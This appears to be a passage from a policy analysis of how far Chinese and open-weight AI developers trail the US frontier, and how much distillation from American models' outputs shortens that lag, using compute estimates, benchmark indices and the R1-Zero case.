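Distillation takes compute to train the student, run the teacher, and train the teacher. A developer that has to do all three would get a better student by using all of that compute to train the student directly. Distillation is the better use of compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. With enough compute and data, ordinary training produces an equally good student.

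Distillation makes training cheaper for the follower largely because somebody else has paid for the teacher. A rival that buys answers through an API pays a fee for running the teacher and almost nothing towards training it. Busbridge and colleagues' results don't show how much such a rival saves, because their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and only in pretraining.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that small models distilled from the open Apertus model needed 2 to 10 times less compute than comparable small models. The student with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.8 × 10²² operations, against 1.7 and 5.6 × 10²² for two slightly larger models trained without that teacher. But running the teacher took another 1.4 × 10²². If the developers had made only this student, the total would have been 2.2 × 10²², more than the lower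 of those two figures, but they made several students from the same outputs. Training the teacher had taken 37 × 10²², more than all of these put together. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured electricity instead and similarly concluded that distillation becomes competitive only when the teacher's energy use is spread across several students or training runs.

### From compute to months

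Policymakers usually care about time more than compute. The two are connected by the yearly growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. If the frontier's effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth factor).

This is how long ago the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. If the growth factor is 10, a tenfold gap equals 12 months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the gap shrinks to 2.5 times, or about 5 months.

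Epoch AI's current figures imply much faster growth. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. For software, its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two gives fiftyfold growth a year, with a range from 10 to 250. The table shows how many months a follower would lag if it started with a tenfold gap.

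| Saving from distillation | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 50× a year | Growth of 250× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 times | 8.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 times | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 times | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, a fourfold saving cuts the follower's lag from about seven months to about three. The follower gains the same four months whatever the size of the original gap, so Z.ai's 19-fold gap would shrink from nine months to just under five. Faster growth shortens every lag in the table but doesn't improve the follower's model relative to the leader's, because each month then brings more progress.

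These figures are calculated rather than observed in real models, and they are probably less precise than they look. The growth figure already includes some of the effect of distillation, because estimates of training compute usually count the student and ignore the teacher, which makes distillation look like better software. The formula also fails for large savings. It would put a follower with a 20-fold saving on a tenfold gap almost four months ahead, but Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without giving access to a higher one.

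The gap may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is quadrupling every year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a follower could only double its spending each year, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to the follower's would also double each year, and after two years that increase would cancel a fourfold saving in compute from distillation.

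### What the student still pays for

Distillation mostly gives a follower a better model for a similar training bill, rather than cutting the bill by a factor of four. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. The base model took 47 of those days. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage when developers usually train on a teacher's worked answers, took about two. A follower can avoid pretraining by starting from somebody else's open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with its Qwen students, but the student's quality then depends on how good that model is.

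Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the model's reasoning training, including earlier versions and data preparation, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3, which shares R1's base model. The share has since risen sharply at some companies, as Cursor's 85% for post-training shows. A teacher can guide this stage by scoring each token of the student's own attempts, but *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that each update then takes slightly more compute than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training steps still became faster in its test, because the student learned from its teacher to write shorter answers. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a follower can use it with an open-weight teacher but generally not with Claude or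 GPT.

Experiments use far more compute than any of this. If distillation cut the compute for final training runs to a quarter and changed nothing else, it would save only 9% of Z.ai's research compute budget and 17% of MiniMax's. To save more, distillation has to replace experiments too, for example by sparing a follower the work of finding good training data. MiniMax's high share for final runs, 23%, is weak evidence that it does. Denain and Wu note that much of that share comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, and that without the Hailuo models it drops to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. They consider this a lower limit, because they couldn't remove the research behind those models from the total. Even so, there is little sign that either company manages with much less experimentation than OpenAI.

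After training, the follower also needs compute to serve its users. By the formula above, training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing one, so pretraining Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took as much compute as processing about 16.5 trillion tokens in use. Serving a popular model eventually takes more compute than pretraining it did. Distillation reduces the compute needed for serving if it lets the follower offer a smaller model. But the follower needs chips for as long as it has customers, and how much that matters for export controls depends on how many chips it can get.

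The queries are the cheapest item. Providers charge by the token, and rates vary by model and are usually higher for answers than for prompts. At an illustrative average of $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek's student models would cost $40,000. The 130 to 325 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude by February would cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or 1–2% of what it spent on research compute in a year. Even at $25 per million, the share would be below 6%. Alibaba's alleged 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would cost $15 million to $38 million at the lower price. Lambert adds that a follower can buy answers as it needs them, whereas a large cluster of chips requires a huge commitment in advance. Buying answers is therefore a very good deal for a company that has money but is short of chips, as long as the provider keeps answering its queries.

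## How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of how far followers trail the frontier range from about one to eight months, and can differ that much for a single model. By the calculation above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about seven months behind without distillation, and about three months behind if distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of four. The published estimates fit either figure. They differ mostly because the people making them count time differently and use different tests.

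### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast. But a government needs the forward-looking lag if it wants to know how long only its own side will have a new capability.

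If both sides improve steadily, the backward-looking lag is the gap in capability divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind on some scale. If the leader gains 20 points a year, it passed the follower's current level six months ago. If the follower gains 12 points a year, it needs ten months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will have gained about 17 more points.

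It isn't clear whether the leaders or the followers are improving faster. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models. Task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models were at the open models' current level 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months earlier (the backward-looking lag). At those rates, open models would reach the closed models' current level in 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months (the forward-looking lag). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, used a broader measure, the Epoch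 Capabilities Index, and found that Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones, which makes the forward-looking lag longer than the backward-looking one.

Real progress also comes in steps, because companies release models only every few months. The table shows a hypothetical leader and follower over a year.

| Date | Leader's best score | Follower's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 90 |
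| 1 May | 112 | 90 |
| 1 July | 112 | 108 |
| 1 October | 124 | 108 |
| 1 December | 124 | 118 |

On 1 July the follower releases a model that scores 108, a score that none of the leader's models matches exactly. The lag is two months if we count back to the leader's first model above 108, six months if we count back to its last model below 108, and a little over three months if we interpolate linearly between those two models. All three figures then grow by a day every day until the follower releases a better model in December. The leader's jump to 124 in October does not affect them, because a backward-looking lag depends only on when the leader passed 108. The forward-looking lag on 1 July is five months, since the follower first passes 112 on 1 December.

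### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published its results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or advanced maths. Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

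The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks chosen to reflect how people use AI. K3 ranked third on the index, and scaling01 estimated that it lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on this measure. At the time, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. A weighted average also doesn't account for how hard each test is.

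The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to correct for difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam design. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, s, which says how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

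Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the scores it has, so a model doesn't need a score on every test. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or slightly more than one point a month.

Two models with capabilities of 150 and 158 would score 50% and 83% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they would score 98.2% and 99.6%. Averaging many easy tests therefore makes the two models look nearly equal, while the formula gives the same eight-point difference in capability from either benchmark.

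On the ECI, scaling01 gave K3 a provisional score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. This score put K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 also fitted smooth trend lines to both countries' models, which avoids the problem of steps but can hide a sudden change of pace. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index.

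For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's and Z.ai's individual trend lines reach it in just under nine months. The definition above counts from K3's launch instead, which would make the lag five to eight months.

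The ECI has weaknesses too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human exam data for which statisticians developed the method. The estimated lag also depends on which frontier model is used for comparison, because frontier scores rise in steps. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, is equivalent to nine months of frontier progress. Most other models have similarly lopsided ranges, though, so part of the error probably cancels when comparing them.

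### Public tests and private tests

The largest recent estimate of the gap is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old.

CAISI also uses item response theory, but it estimates a difficulty for every task and gives five subject areas equal weight. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. On familiar public tests, V4 Pro was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 90% against 96% on GPQA Diamond and 96% against 99% on a set of competition maths problems. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote that involves rewriting working software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Overall, V4 Pro was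 460 points behind on CAISI's scale, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge. But Artificial Analysis, which has no such role, found a similar effect when it replaced much of its index in October 2026. Private tests and held-out answers now make up 60% of the weight. Just before the change, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new version, Moonshot's model scored 46 and Astra scored 57. Although Moonshot's model hadn't changed, its distance from the top model grew from 3 points to 12.

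That doesn't prove Moonshot had tuned its model to the old tests. The new ones also cover harder work, including scientific research tasks, where K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Astra 63%. On one demanding test of agents working at a command line, K3.1 Pro outscored every other model.

### The estimates side by side

The table also uses figures from two other sources. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 465*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, from December 2026, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time.

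| Published | Source | Follower | Measure | Backward-looking lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | Clark, from the UK institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
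| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

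Several groups measured how far behind Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) put it 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The UK institute put it 4.3 months behind on 70 short hacking tests, but almost seven months behind on a simulated operation with many sequential steps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag was therefore about twice as long on some of the harder or less familiar tests. Three or four months is a reasonable estimate for the best followers in everyday use, but the evidence favours six to eight months for long or unfamiliar tasks.

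The table mixes Chinese models with open-weight ones, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American companies release open ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls don't restrict Amazon's access to chips, so a long lag doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of them.

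Another widely reported figure can't be converted into months. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. That percentage appears to come from ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so the percentage means little. Under the usual formula, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

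### How the gap has moved

Open-weight models were far behind at first. In a SemiAnalysis comparison that used the benchmarks of each model's period and set the best result at 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o, then seven months old. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the gap was smallest around that time.

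Since then the overall gap has gone up and down without a clear trend. Epoch AI's average gap was 7 ECI points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, and Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on 1 September. Hacking is an exception, at least in the UK institute's data, where the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Interconnects argues that the gap persists because closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

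Forecasts of when the gap would close have so far been inaccurate. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend line on Artificial Analysis's index and predicted that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the gap on that date and found the best open model 93 days behind.

That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on the Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached that level on 1 September. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days later, and released its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. Raschka dates the model from the release of its weights, which is appropriate for open models but adds 12 days to Moonshot's lag as a developer.

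In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved the frontier to 368 on the same index. As in the invented example, the backward-looking lag still grew by only a day at a time. The change is clearer on the Intelligence Index, where O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. That widened K3.1 Pro's gap from the top from 12 points to 19 in about two weeks. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also lead the ECI, but K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have a published ECI score. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee competent work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

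### What makes the gap look smaller or larger

Tuning to public benchmarks probably makes followers look closer than they are. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Clark suspected such tuning in Kimi K3, which seemed brittle to him despite its high scores. But American companies also have an incentive to tune, so tuning explains the larger lag on private tests only if followers do more of it.

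Poor testing can make followers look further behind than they are. Getting the best out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, may require the right instructions, software and settings, and outsiders often know the leading American models better. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the prompt, but other testers may not. In its tests of ability, CAISI also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but the resulting gap may be larger than the gap between the products customers can use.

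Estimates of the lag also depend on how much text a model generates before it answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*) notes that K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, where it typically used many more tokens than its American rivals. He put it at least four months behind, and more likely six. By November, in contrast, the leading model, Fable 5.2, used almost four times as many tokens as the median model on the Intelligence Index, and took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Effort can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, well below K3.1 Pro's 46. A comparison at equal cost could therefore give quite a different lag. It would still leave out how many copies of a model each side can run at once. That number depends directly on chips, and scaling01 thinks it would matter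 a great deal in a serious contest.

The hardest bias to correct comes from models that companies have finished but not released. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. On the Progress Index, Moonshot first passed Fable 5 with K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its lag was four and a half months counting from the public release of Fable 5, six and a half from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and eight from Anthropic's internal use. Moonshot presumably also had K3.1 Pro for some time before launching it, which would shorten all three lags.

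## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Distillation probably saves followers some months, but nobody has measured how many. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. Lambert, in his February Interconnects essay, would not call it "a crucial factor" in the abilities those companies add after pretraining. Both accept that Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs, but they disagree about where the developers would be if they hadn't.

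### The missing comparison

Suppose a follower's new model scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and that without a frontier model's outputs the same developer would have reached 146 on the same day. Distillation then contributed 4 points, or about three and a half months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. But outsiders can only test the model that scored 150, because nobody trained the other one. The earlier calculation, in which a fourfold reduction in compute took four months off the lag, doesn't measure distillation's contribution either, since it assumes the reduction.

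Proof that a follower used a teacher doesn't show how much the teacher helped, either. According to a blog post, *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Both are signs that text from American models got into the training data, perhaps partly through ordinary web pages, but they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. The joint advisory's list of Moonshot's teachers also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Neither is likely to have given Moonshot a frontier ability that it lacked.

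The answer also depends on what the follower would have used instead.

| What the follower loses | What it can still use | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One or two companies' models | Other companies' models, open-weight models, human experts, its own model's attempts | Moonshot's change of teachers |
| All closed American models | Open-weight models, human experts, its own model's attempts | The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, in part |
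| All text by stronger models, including text on the web | Human experts, its own model's attempts | DeepSeek's R1-Zero, in part |

Each row removes more than the one above it, so the effect should grow down the table. The policy dispute is mostly about the first two rows, because no safeguard can remove text that is already on the web.

Even with perfect information, it might not be possible to say what percentage of a model's progress comes from distillation. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of tasks before post-training, 30% after imitating a teacher, 20% after reinforcement learning alone and 60% after both. Without the teacher it would lose 40 points, and without reinforcement learning it would lose 30. Those losses total 70 points, but the model gained only 55. Someone could fairly call either method the core of its progress.

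### The case of Kimi K3

The most specific accusation came on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). The joint advisory repeated the claim in September and called the amount of Fable data "significant". Neither statement includes an estimate of how much the data improved K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. It also called distillation widespread in both China and the United States, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

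Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. If a training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, Moonshot must have done most of K3's pretraining before it could buy answers from Fable. Those answers could still have helped in the last stages, since fine-tuning can take just a few days.

K3's score gives another rough limit, this one on how much Fable can have added to what Moonshot could already do. scaling01's provisional ECI score for K3 was about 4 points above Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's April model. Fable can have added roughly 4 points at most, since that gain also includes the effect of everything else Moonshot changed between the two models. The limit isn't firm because both scores are uncertain, and older Claude models may have contributed to K2.6.

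According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios accused Moonshot in the same post of acquiring restricted servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand. More compute would also have produced a better model. If both accusations are true, we can't tell from K3's quality whether distillation or the extra compute helped more.

### Timing and quantity

If distillation drives the followers' progress, they should have sped up when they began to distil heavily. The joint advisory dates Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, and Alibaba's and MiniMax's to late 2025. Chinese models seem to have improved faster from about August 2025. Anthropic argues that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

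But followers would probably have sped up anyway, because catching up had become easier. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models and the parameters of one, so other developers no longer had to find out for themselves what worked. Benchmark scores may also overstate the speed-up. Lambert thinks Chinese developers approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. If more of them did this from mid-2025, their scores would have risen faster than their abilities.

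The overall gap doesn't clearly support Anthropic's account either. Epoch AI found that it changed little between October 2025 and May 2026, while Chinese companies were allegedly distilling on a large scale. This is consistent with distillation having kept the followers from falling further behind, but also with it having made little difference.

Comparing companies is more promising. If distillation matters most, the heaviest distillers should have the best models, other things being equal. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few for a developer of its standing, and Lambert suspects that a small team made them without most of the company knowing. Alibaba's alleged total by September was more than six times Moonshot's, yet Moonshot had the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison.

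But other things are far from equal, because a company that is further behind has more reason to distil. Heavy distillers would therefore look weak even if distillation helped all of them. Anthropic's counts also cover only Claude, while the joint advisory says DeepSeek distilled OpenAI, Google and xAI models too. Even 150,000 exchanges can be enough for one purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company trained one of R1's graders on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 answers with safety labels. If DeepSeek used most of its exchanges to collect scores from Claude, which is consistent with one of Anthropic's allegations, those exchanges could have supplied much of the data for a grader. Lambert's judgement that the effect was negligible is still plausible for the model as a whole.

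### Learning to reason without a teacher

The strongest evidence that a follower can make progress without a teacher model comes from R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built on the way to R1. DeepSeek started with its own pretrained model, V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, so R1-Zero never imitated worked examples of reasoning in post-training. In each training step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but neither depended on how it reasoned.

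Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and partway through training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

The table compares it with the finished R1, which DeepSeek also trained on worked examples.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
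| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero was almost as good as R1 at maths and better at science, but it mixed Chinese and English in its answers and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek didn't need an American model to fix this. By its own account, it took R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a more natural style, used V3 to rewrite more, and checked the results by hand. R1's training began with a few thousand of these examples.

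One objection is that V3-Base may already have learned to reason from American models. The starting point matters because, as computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, reinforcement learning can move a correct answer to the top of the model's list of guesses only if it is already somewhere near the top. A 15.6% success rate is enough for this. If every problem had that chance of success, all 16 attempts would fail on only about 7% of problems.

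DeepSeek responded to the objection in a supplement released when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company said it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly.

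DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone took it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released the model, it scored 18.1% against 4.6%. The model can't have seen o1's reasoning, though it may well have seen answers from GPT-4. So a model can develop better reasoning without a reasoning model to copy. But 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the base model accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek reports that its own early attempts with small models produced no meaningful gains.

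The joint advisory does little to weaken this evidence. Every model it lists as a teacher of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out after the original R1, except GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps their smaller versions. It doesn't list o1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning.

But R1-Zero provides the weakest evidence about the skills that followers allegedly copy most. A program can check a maths answer in a moment, but software engineering tasks take much longer to check, and DeepSeek says this kept it from applying much reinforcement learning to them. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in a standard set of real software faults, modestly more than V3's 42.0%. By 2026 the alleged campaigns were aimed largely at coding and at agents that use tools. A follower could also teach its model those skills through trial and error, but it would need many realistic tasks and much more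 compute than for maths, so a teacher's records would save more of both.

Published inventions provide similar evidence. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's "agent swarm", in which many agents share a task, as homegrown. A customer can't work out a training algorithm from a model's answers, so these companies clearly do serious research. But the gain from a single invention is easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek's GRPO removes the need for the second large model that the standard method, PPO, trains to predict rewards. In DeepSeek's maths test, GRPO easily beat PPO with PPO's usual settings, but PPO nearly caught up after tuning. GRPO's main advantage was needing less compute and less tuning. A company can also invent a better training method and still rely on Claude for the training data.

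### When the teachers became harder to copy

The closest thing to an experiment on this question began when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation. Reuters reported the first signs of an effect on 26 November 2026, in a story also published as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to the stronger safeguards. This person said Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new US restrictions on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

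The new restrictions on remote use of chips took effect on 19 November, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the safeguards. Roughly, though, the account suggests that the safeguards explain part of the one-to-two-month slip from November to the end of December, and that the restrictions caused the further slip into 2027. If the source is right, the safeguards had delayed this Z.ai model by less than two months.

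Even that may be too much to attribute to the safeguards. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, and a jump of that size can itself cause delays. Z.ai might also have changed its plans in anticipation of the new rule. But the safeguards' effect could grow if they keep improving or if Z.ai runs out of answers it has already collected. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters because of a new design. If that is true, Z.ai was still making progress without easy access to its teacher models.

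The joint advisory doesn't name Tencent among the six companies it accuses, but Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). In that article, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, a market research company, blames the chip controls for such delays. A Chinese developer can evidently fall behind schedule without anyone having cut it off from a teacher model it was known to use. Tencent may still have distilled without being caught. Anthropic's February announcement, for example, didn't mention Alibaba, but four months later Anthropic made its largest allegation against that company.

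Moonshot responded to the safeguards by switching to Google's and Meta's models. Constantin recounts that Reuters' source also said the safeguards had slowed the company's work. The search for substitutes suggests that Moonshot finds a teacher's outputs valuable. It also means that losing Claude and GPT takes away only part of what Moonshot had gained from them. Kimi K4 will be the next test, but if Moonshot also loses its overseas compute, either loss could explain a late or disappointing K4. Reuters' sources estimated the delay only for the loss of compute, which they said could double the usual six months between major releases.

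### Where the two sides differ

The joint advisory says that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The agencies may have further evidence they can't publish, but this inference is weak. Scale shows that the companies thought the outputs were worth the effort. Claude's answers cost a small fraction of a research budget, so buying them in bulk would make sense even for a modest improvement.

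Sceptics argue that a follower can replace most of what it gets from a teacher. Lambert stresses that a follower must still do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Interconnected describes China's lack of a data industry as a market problem that demand would soon correct, because selling expert-written examples needs little capital or technology. It predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Even Fedasiuk, who wants the US government to be ready to sanction companies that distil through fraud, concludes that stopping them "will slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

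The sceptics have the stronger argument that followers could continue without distillation. R1-Zero is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers can only copy, and the delays that Reuters reported are so far a matter of weeks or months. Their case that the effect is small is weaker, because a replacement that arrives six months later is of little use to a company trying to stay four months behind. The independents also appear to depend more on their teacher models for agent skills than DeepSeek did for maths. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. An official who expects the next few months of AI development to be decisive could accept Fedasiuk's conclusion and still regard distillation as a central threat.

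### What would settle it

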